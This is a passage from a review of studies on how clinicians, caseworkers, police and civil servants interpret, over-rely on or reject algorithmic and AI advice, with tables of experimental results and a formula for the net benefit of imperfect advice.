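Staff can also treat alerts as orders. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was told by his charge nurse to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman after a sepsis flag appeared. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The charge nurse may have misread the flag as a diagnosis, or may have known it was only a warning but felt bound by the protocol attached to it.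 The account is Hart's, and the hospital declined to comment.

Other nurses could not tell what an alert referred to. UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said the alerts reported changes without specifics. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe said the signs it measured change late in that kind of stroke. A nurse who believed the managers might have been reassured by the lack of an alert when a patient was hard to wake. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

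Complaints about false alerts should be compared with what a good tool can achieve. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. If so, the team's alerts were right far more often than Epic's newer sepsis alerts. They could still be a burden, because hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were very ill.

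### Radiologists who questioned the output

People can sometimes use a tool well without understanding how it works. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The radiologists formed their own opinion of a scan before looking at the AI result. In every department, the AI result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw, and the results came without explanations.

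| Department and task | What the tool showed | What radiologists usually did when they disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, finding lung cancer | Circles around suspected nodules | Examined each marked area again, then accepted or rejected the mark |
| Breast, finding breast cancer | Shapes around suspected cancers | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark |
| Children's, estimating bone age | An age in years and months, labelled normal or abnormal | Looked again at the same X-ray and kept their own estimate |

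Only the chest radiologists regularly used the results. When the tool marked something they had not, they zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist, given three unexpected marks, accepted two and rejected the third, and another recognised two marks as normal bone. The radiologists didn't know why the tool had marked a spot, but they could find out whether it was a nodule. The Allegheny screeners could also check the tool's output, by comparing a score with the family's records.

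Breast radiologists had less time, each assessing more than 100 patients a day at under three minutes per patient. After years of seeing the tool mark harmless tissue, most of them thought it was of little use. Published research suggested that it detected cancers about as well as trained radiologists, so they may have been dismissing useful marks. But one radiologist said they would still order a biopsy of a worrying area that the tool had not marked, which is sound because the tool misses some cancers.

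Radiologists using the bone-age tool could not understand how it arrived at "11 years 8 months", because they normally compare a child's hand with a book of standard X-rays spaced a year apart. One thought the software was estimating a point between two standards. If so, an estimate given in months isn't necessarily accurate to the month.

In published tests, the tool's results matched radiologists' judgments on whether a child's bone age was normal in more than 95 percent of cases. At this hospital, the tool's age estimate roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because two estimates a year apart may both fall within the normal range for a child. A radiologist who judged the tool by its exact estimate might therefore reject it even when both estimates gave the same answer on whether the bone age was normal, which was what mattered for treatment.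 The algorithm's makers could produce maps showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced a result, but the hospital had not installed them.

Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the differences between departments to how much time radiologists had, how much the tool reduced their uncertainty, and whether they had other images to check its results against. Seniority and attitudes to AI did not explain the differences. The researchers had no long-term results for patients, so they could not say whether the chest department's method led to better diagnoses.

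### What a record of disagreement can show

Datasets that cover many more decisions don't record what people were thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analyses 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists in a US health system checked for blood clots in the lungs. An AI program moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the program's positive results in the first year and 12 percent in the second.

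Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the drop could reflect learning or automation bias. Radiologists may have discovered that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The hospital system also improved the program's display during the study, which might have made a correct finding easier to see.

The 12 percent rejection rate is hard to judge without knowing how many alerts were false. The paper cites an average sensitivity of 88 percent and an average specificity of 86 percent for programs of this kind. If 15 of every 100 scans show a clot, a program with average accuracy would be wrong in nearly half of its alerts, and radiologists who rejected only 12 percent would be accepting many false ones. If the program in this hospital system was much more accurate, 12 percent could be about right.

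Even detailed computer logs do not establish why radiologists disagree with an algorithm's results. Radiologists who rarely moved the cursor over an alert agreed with 81 percent of the positive results, as did those who did it most often. The middle group agreed with 91 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely used the cursor this way were bypassing the alerts, while those who did it most often were examining them closely, so the same rate of disagreement may have come from opposite habits. Some radiologists rejected half of all positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

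Death rates stayed about the same after the program was introduced, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. That is reassuring about the service as a whole, but a few missed clots or unnecessary treatments would be hard to detect in the overall death rate. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the program had not flagged, 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, but treatment might have dissolved it by then.

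### Generated notes, assistants and emergency calls

Clinics have quickly adopted AI software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Scientific American reports that studies have found time savings ranging from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day. These figures don't show how well doctors check the drafts. A doctor who signs a note unread saves more time than one who corrects it, so a large saving could be a sign that doctors aren't checking the drafts.

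Stanford Medicine has introduced ChatEHR, an LLM assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. One doctor said it found buried information that helped a team diagnose cancer. This one success doesn't establish how often users assume that a patient has no allergy because the assistant reports no mention of one, when it may have missed the entry. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya calls patients before a heart procedure. The laboratory's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse testified that nurses still have to check its work.

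Emergency call handlers can't see the patient, so they have little to check an output against. Community health workers can see the patient but may have no scan or colleague to consult when the software seems wrong. Both groups may therefore depend more than radiologists do on a clear explanation of what the output means.

UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a test, based on 12 real emergency calls, that compared an AI system's CPR instructions with those of the dispatchers. The system took the dispatcher's place, so the test does not show how dispatchers would interpret or use its output.

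Dispatchers also vary in their decisions without AI. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the Copenhagen area alerted nearby volunteers in only 57 percent of the cardiac arrests that qualified. If an AI tool had recommended an alert in every qualifying case, the 43 percent without one might have looked like algorithm aversion.

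## Experiments with public officials

Researchers can measure how much a tool's advice changes decisions by varying the advice at random and comparing what people decide. In one experiment, Dutch civil servants trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert. In another, wrong suggestions from a chatbot led American benefits advisers to make errors that most colleagues working without the chatbot avoided. Few researchers asked participants what they thought an output meant, so the experiments provide better evidence about reliance than about interpretation bias.

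### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short written cases that participants judge as if they were deciding them at work. A computer randomly selects which advice each participant sees. Groups given different advice should therefore be alike on average, and a clear difference between their decisions must come from the advice.

A study's findings depend on which groups it compares. Suppose 60 percent of officials follow a wrong recommendation from an algorithm, and 60 percent follow the same recommendation from a human expert. A researcher who compares only these groups will find no special trust in algorithms, although most of the officials made a mistake. A third group that received no recommendation would show how many people the advice misled. If 20 percent of that group made the same mistake, the advice would account for the other 40 percentage points.

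Some researchers observe each participant's decisions before and after giving them advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this method to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants classify ten aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also tell participants how much testing and training the adviser has had, which is more than many frontline workers learn about their own software.

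### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, tested for automation bias by asking participants to decide which of several teachers should lose a temporary contract. Participants saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

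In the first study, 605 Dutch citizens followed the algorithm about as often as the expert. The second study, with 904 citizens, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence. People followed the prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

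The studies on automation bias tested whether people deferred more to algorithms than to human advisers, so they could not detect people who deferred too much to both. Earlier experiments on criminal cases, by Green and Chen and by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also found no clear evidence that lay people defer to risk scores by default. In a 2022 study by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, however, participants trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than experts' assessments, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than lay people.

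A vignette may also make checking unusually easy, because the contradictory evidence is on the same page as the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A caseworker who has to open another database to find the contradiction may therefore follow wrong advice more often than they would in a vignette.

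### Did a scandal change the civil servants' answers?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They suggest that the pattern from the second study disappeared because the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

The explanation is plausible, but the third study differed from the second in its participants as well as its timing. Civil servants may have more practice than other citizens at applying rules equally and giving reasons for decisions, so they might have ignored the stereotype even before the scandal. Testing a new group of citizens after the scandal would have helped show whether the scandal or the change in participants mattered more. If those citizens had also stopped favouring stereotypical advice,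 the scandal would be the more likely cause.

Alternatively, civil servants may have given the answers they thought would look good. After months of news about discrimination, an official who reads about a teacher from an ethnic minority can easily guess what the researchers are testing. That official might answer carefully in a survey and still act on a stereotype at work. A scandal would increase both real awareness and the wish to appear fair, so researchers can't separate the two using survey answers alone. Records of decisions on real cases before and after the scandal would be better evidence.

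Chance could also have played a part. An effect can be statistically significant in one study and not in the next without having changed, so establishing a change requires comparing the two estimates directly. The third study was the largest, so a small sample is not an obvious reason for the missing effect. Its result still doesn't prove that civil servants are immune to selective adherence, especially as their colleagues in the benefits system had been at the centre of the scandal.

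In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out a replication that addresses part of this question. They make some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide, on the theory that people who expect to justify a decision think about it more carefully. If accountability reduces selective adherence, fear of scrutiny could explain some of the civil servants' behavior without any change in their beliefs about algorithms.

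### Police officers and advice that fits

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether police officers prefer advice that agrees with their own professional judgement. They sent a survey to about 400 Dutch officers and analysed answers from 124, who completed 294 vignettes between them. Each vignette described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. The officer had to choose one of two places to wait for the fleeing offender, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

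The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would choose. For the robbery, most would choose the one near the motorway, because such offenders usually escape in fast cars. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, and their ratings were 0.38 points lower when the recommendation went against this professional judgement. Adding a short explanation made no statistically significant difference.

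Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought", but their figures support a weaker claim. Average trust in recommendations that went against professional judgement was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, both above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the recommendation by about 28 percent. On that estimate, a difference of 0.38 points would raise the chance of following the advice from 50 percent to only about 52 percent for an officer evenly split between the two places.

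The analysis also left out a group of officers who received no recommendation, so it can't show how often the AI changed an officer's mind. The vignettes had no right answer either. An officer who knows that robbers use the motorway has a good reason to doubt a system that recommends waiting elsewhere, and would be wrong only if the system had better information.

The explanations may have failed because they contained little information about the system. For the robbery, officers read either that suspects often flee by motorway, which they already knew, or that waiting at the other place would stop the suspects from reaching a neighbouring town. Neither version included how often the system's predictions came true.

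Experts working on familiar tasks may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other studies had paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether an offender would reoffend, and those workers had a reason to finish quickly.

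### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Their task was similar to one public officials face, though they were not sampled as public officials. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier exercise.

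Some participants decided without AI. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

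Even this limited reliance changed whom participants chose. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this, because a person who rejects many recommendations can still be swayed by the rest.

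Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred. But participants' stated preferences affected their choices as much without an AI as with one, so the experiment gives no sign that either system made people act more on their prejudices. In later interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers from the experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

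### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

A score can change a decision even when the user reads it correctly. Green and Chen showed this in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts* (2021). They asked 2,140 lay people to decide whether to release defendants before trial or approve government loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention takes away a defendant's freedom and a loan may be worth making even if the borrower might default.

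Seeing a risk score made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task they became more cautious, which cut government aid by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial task they responded more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent. A loan officer may correctly read a score as a 20 percent chance of default and still refuse a loan that would have seemed worthwhile without the number. Better explanations of the score would not necessarily prevent this, because the officer has not misread it.

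Judges may also give the same risk information different weight for different defendants. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 US judges a sentencing vignette. Adding a risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. This could be interpretation bias, if judges thought a given risk level meant something worse in a poor person, or selective adherence, if they read it the same way but were more willing to act on it when the defendant was poor.

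*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers gave a judge the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, in randomly chosen cases. The tool scores the risk that defendants will miss court or be arrested again, and flags the risk of a violent offence. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases them on a signed promise to return.

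*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75 percent of cases where the judge had seen it and about 70 percent where the judge had not. The 75 percent figure alone would greatly overstate the tool's influence, because the judge would have made most of those decisions anyway. The recommendations did not make the judge better at telling who needed cash bail. The study included only one judge, and others might respond differently.

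The recommendation is also easy to misread. Its formula considers the county's resources and tolerance for misbehaviour as well as the scores, so a judge who reads "cash bail" as a prediction that the defendant will probably flee would be mistaking local policy for a fact about the person. The experiment measured the judge's decisions but did not test whether the judge understood this.

### A trial with real families

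Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children reported to child protection services in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. About 170 workers took part, meeting each weekday morning in teams of about five to decide which families to investigate. Unlike participants in vignette studies, they had a queue of cases, colleagues to ask and families to answer to if a decision was wrong.

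The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in about half of the families, chosen at random. Like the tool in Allegheny County, the score predicted removal from home within two years. A worker first read the allegation aloud, and then someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores. Using the scores was voluntary, and the notes show that teams used them for at least 73 percent of the families whose scores were available.

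Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children whom the agency removed during the trial and those it did not. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

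Teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They directed investigations towards children who were at greater risk of harm for reasons the score did not fully capture. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they spent less effort searching old records and gave more attention to the current allegation and recent changes in the family. Measuring only how often workers agreed with the score would have shown little effect and missed the improvement.

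The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary attention to some Black families, since teams with access investigated Black children with low scores less often. But Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample, so this estimate is less reliable.

Workers received training before the trial that included examples of when not to follow the score. State law requires the agency to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, however low the score, even if the child has no history. The agency should not investigate a new allegation that does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and a high score. The same trained workers handled families with and without scores, so the trial measures the effect of the tool, not the training. The trial is still evidence that a risk score can help when staff know what goes into it, discuss it together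 and remain free to disagree with it.

### Benefits advisers and a chatbot

Generated text poses a different problem because an answer may be right or wrong but has no score attached. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food assistance but do not decide their claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment.

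A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions without help and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. On average, caseworkers with suggestions got 70 percent right. Those with the least accurate chatbots got 57 percent, and those with the most accurate got 76 percent.

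To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which at least some participants had seen one.

| Difficulty of question | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. Only four questions were in the easy group, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with caseworkers abandoning their own correct answers. An agency that adopts a chatbot for difficult cases should therefore also consider the risk of errors in routine ones.

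Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy rose more slowly than the chatbot's once the chatbot's passed about 80 percent. They attribute it to a lack of trust. But nobody had told the caseworkers how accurate their chatbot was, so it may have been reasonable to reject a suggestion about an unfamiliar rule.

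Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They said they followed about 70 percent of its suggestions, and this hardly varied with the chatbot's quality. How much they relied on it seems to have depended more on the person than on whether the advice was good.

The test left out some of the difficulties of real work, since caseworkers did not have to write their own questions to the chatbot and chose answers from a list instead of composing them for a client. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* also describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline. It gives the average improvement in the controlled trial as 40 percent. This is probably a relative figure, since a rise of 21 percentage points from 49 percent is an increase of about 43 percent.

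### What participants thought the output meant

Most of these experiments record only what people chose, so they can't distinguish people who misread an output from those who understood it and followed it anyway. The Colorado trial shows how much that difference could matter. The screen showed each score beside the chance that the child would be removed within two years, which was below half a percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for 15 and 48 percent for 20. Workers knew that the chance did not rise evenly with the score, but their discussions seem to have mentioned only the score. A newcomer who heard "15 out of 20" in a meeting could easily assume the risk was 75 percent. Grimon and Mills did not test whether anyone made that mistake, and the teams' good results suggest that any such mistakes were not disastrous.

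Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers how accurate they thought the chatbot was. Someone who believes a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, when it is right 60 percent of the time, overvalues its suggestions. McPhee and colleagues went further and asked judges and juvenile court staff to estimate the chance of reoffending. The estimates showed that people attached their own meanings to the risk bands.

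Other researchers could easily add similar questions, as long as they ask them after each decision. A participant who has to explain a score before using it may think about it more carefully than a caseworker normally would.

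## Experiments with clinicians

A written medical case usually has a correct answer, so researchers can measure how much right advice improves clinicians' answers and how much wrong advice worsens them. Early experiments mostly tested for harm and found it even among very experienced clinicians. Newer experiments also show doctors failing to use good advice, which matters more now that some models outscore doctors on such cases.

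### A model trained to be wrong

Before their work on software that defers to clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment with deliberately biased advice and published it in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, as clinicians did in the later study.

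Participants first judged two cases alone and were right 73 percent of the time. They then judged six with an AI prediction, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased, for example to give a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps that coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

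| Source of the prediction | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change in accuracy with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the loss from the biased models by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the predictions. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

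Jabbour's account comes close to describing interpretation bias. She said that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A clinician may misread the heatmap by taking the coloured area for the site of the disease, or may understand it and still not ask why a model for pneumonia is relying on bones. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two mistakes.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

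Also in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

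| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The inexperienced were also the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high, which in practice could mean needless tests. The gap between the last two columns includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from correct suggestions. The two can't be separated because nobody read the mammograms unaided.

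In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without software that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The false marks included harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which a specialist may recognise on sight. This study had nine readers and the other had five very experienced ones, so together they can't settle how far expertise protects against being misled by software.

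A tool can also mislead by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the UK's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI's prompts and 39 percent with them. They may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was present, or searched less carefully.

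Some clinicians interpret an image correctly but still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an LLM. In 19 percent of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Training in reading mammograms would not have prevented these changes.

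Seeing patients' outcomes may not correct the error either. *Doctors Continued to Trust Erroneous AI Prompts Despite Recovery Data*, a Russian article by Khusainov (2026), reports two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians. The physicians treated imaginary patients with an unproven drug after an AI system had classed each patient as more or less likely to respond. They learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, but they often kept following a wrong classification. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

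### Explanations and citations

Heatmaps have had little effect in other experiments too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with a prediction and a heatmap of the areas it was based on. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a possible benefit from explanations in recognising genetic syndromes from faces. Participants' confidence fell further after a wrong prediction when they also saw an explanation, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

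Written explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

LLMs increasingly cite sources, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from an LLM system called CORA with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the citations seem to have improved their answers when CORA was right and worsened them when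 it was wrong.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong | Physician switched to CORA's answer in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) | Physician switched in 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the physician was right | Physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 decisions (35%) | Physician kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

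A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. A physician who takes a relevant passage as proof has misread the output, even if the passage is accurate. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a relevant citation that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look checkable.

The experiment can't prove that the citations caused the reversals, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already leaning towards it may have rated its passages more highly. The most worrying figure is also based on only 23 decisions. A stronger test would randomly attach good, irrelevant or contradictory passages to the same answers.

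### Doctors who gained little from an LLM

The opposite problem became prominent when a trial gave doctors a capable model and found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

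The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without. The estimated difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent on the same cases.

The doctors may not have seen the same answers that Goh and colleagues got from GPT-4, so they did not necessarily ignore correct ones. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had to write theirs unaided. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. A doctor who treats a chatbot like a search engine may ask which diseases cause a low sodium level and get a correct but general list. Pasting in the whole case and asking which findings count against the leading diagnosis would be more useful. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, since missing evidence earned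 no points and a busy doctor may write less than a chatbot.

A doctor who sees a good answer on the screen still has to decide how much weight to give it. Sánchez suggests that this is harder for a diagnosis than for a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look again at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez also lists attachment to a first impression among the possible reasons for the result, but notes that the trial tested none of them.

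Simple distrust of machines seems an unlikely explanation. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or a human specialist. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as AI or human. Dutch civil servants had also trusted an algorithm and an expert equally.

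### What later trials found

Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without, although *AI Consilium* reports that they also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues addressed the possibility that doctors lacked skill in prompting by building a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working through a diagnosis with a doctor. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with it than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but again no better than the AI alone. Sánchez concludes that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnosis, based on Goh and colleagues' trial but not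 this one.

An extended version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases that general doctors had referred to specialists, using conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for two. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone.

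The chat records help explain why. Some physicians never used GPT-5.4, and those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. Many left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone, because the two tended to miss different things. Physicians who sent more messages did not score higher, so longer conversations alone would probably not close the gap.

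Some of the unused advice may not have been a real loss. Much of what the physicians' plans lacked was counselling and follow-up, and the automated grader often marked an action as missing when the physician had implied it but not written it down. But this also affected the AI systems' plans, and it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### How often the tool can be wrong

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how people respond to it. Let *p* be the share of wrong advice, *G* the gain in accuracy when the advice is right and *L* the loss when it is wrong. The net change in accuracy is:

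$$\text{Net change} = (1-p) \times G - p \times L$$

The gains and losses cancel out when the tool's error rate, *p*, equals *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the tool is wrong more often than that, clinicians would do better without it.

The formula can be applied to the counts from Chanda and colleagues' experiment. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' accuracy in those rose from 73 to 90 percent, a gain of about 16 points. In the other 92, where CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52 to 34 percent, a loss of about 18 points. Weighting the gain and loss by CORA's error rate of 12.5 percent gives a net gain of 11.8 points, which matches the overall result.

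The next table varies *p* while keeping each experiment's gain and loss fixed. For Jabbour and colleagues, *p* is the share of cases in which clinicians see a biased model instead of the reasonably accurate one, which also made some mistakes. The Jabbour figures are for clinicians who were not shown heatmaps.

| Share of wrong advice or biased predictions | Net change, Chanda and colleagues | Net change, Jabbour and colleagues |
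|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14.4 points | +2.2 points |
| 20% | +9.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 40% | +2.3 points | −2.8 points |
| 60% | −4.6 points | −5.6 points |

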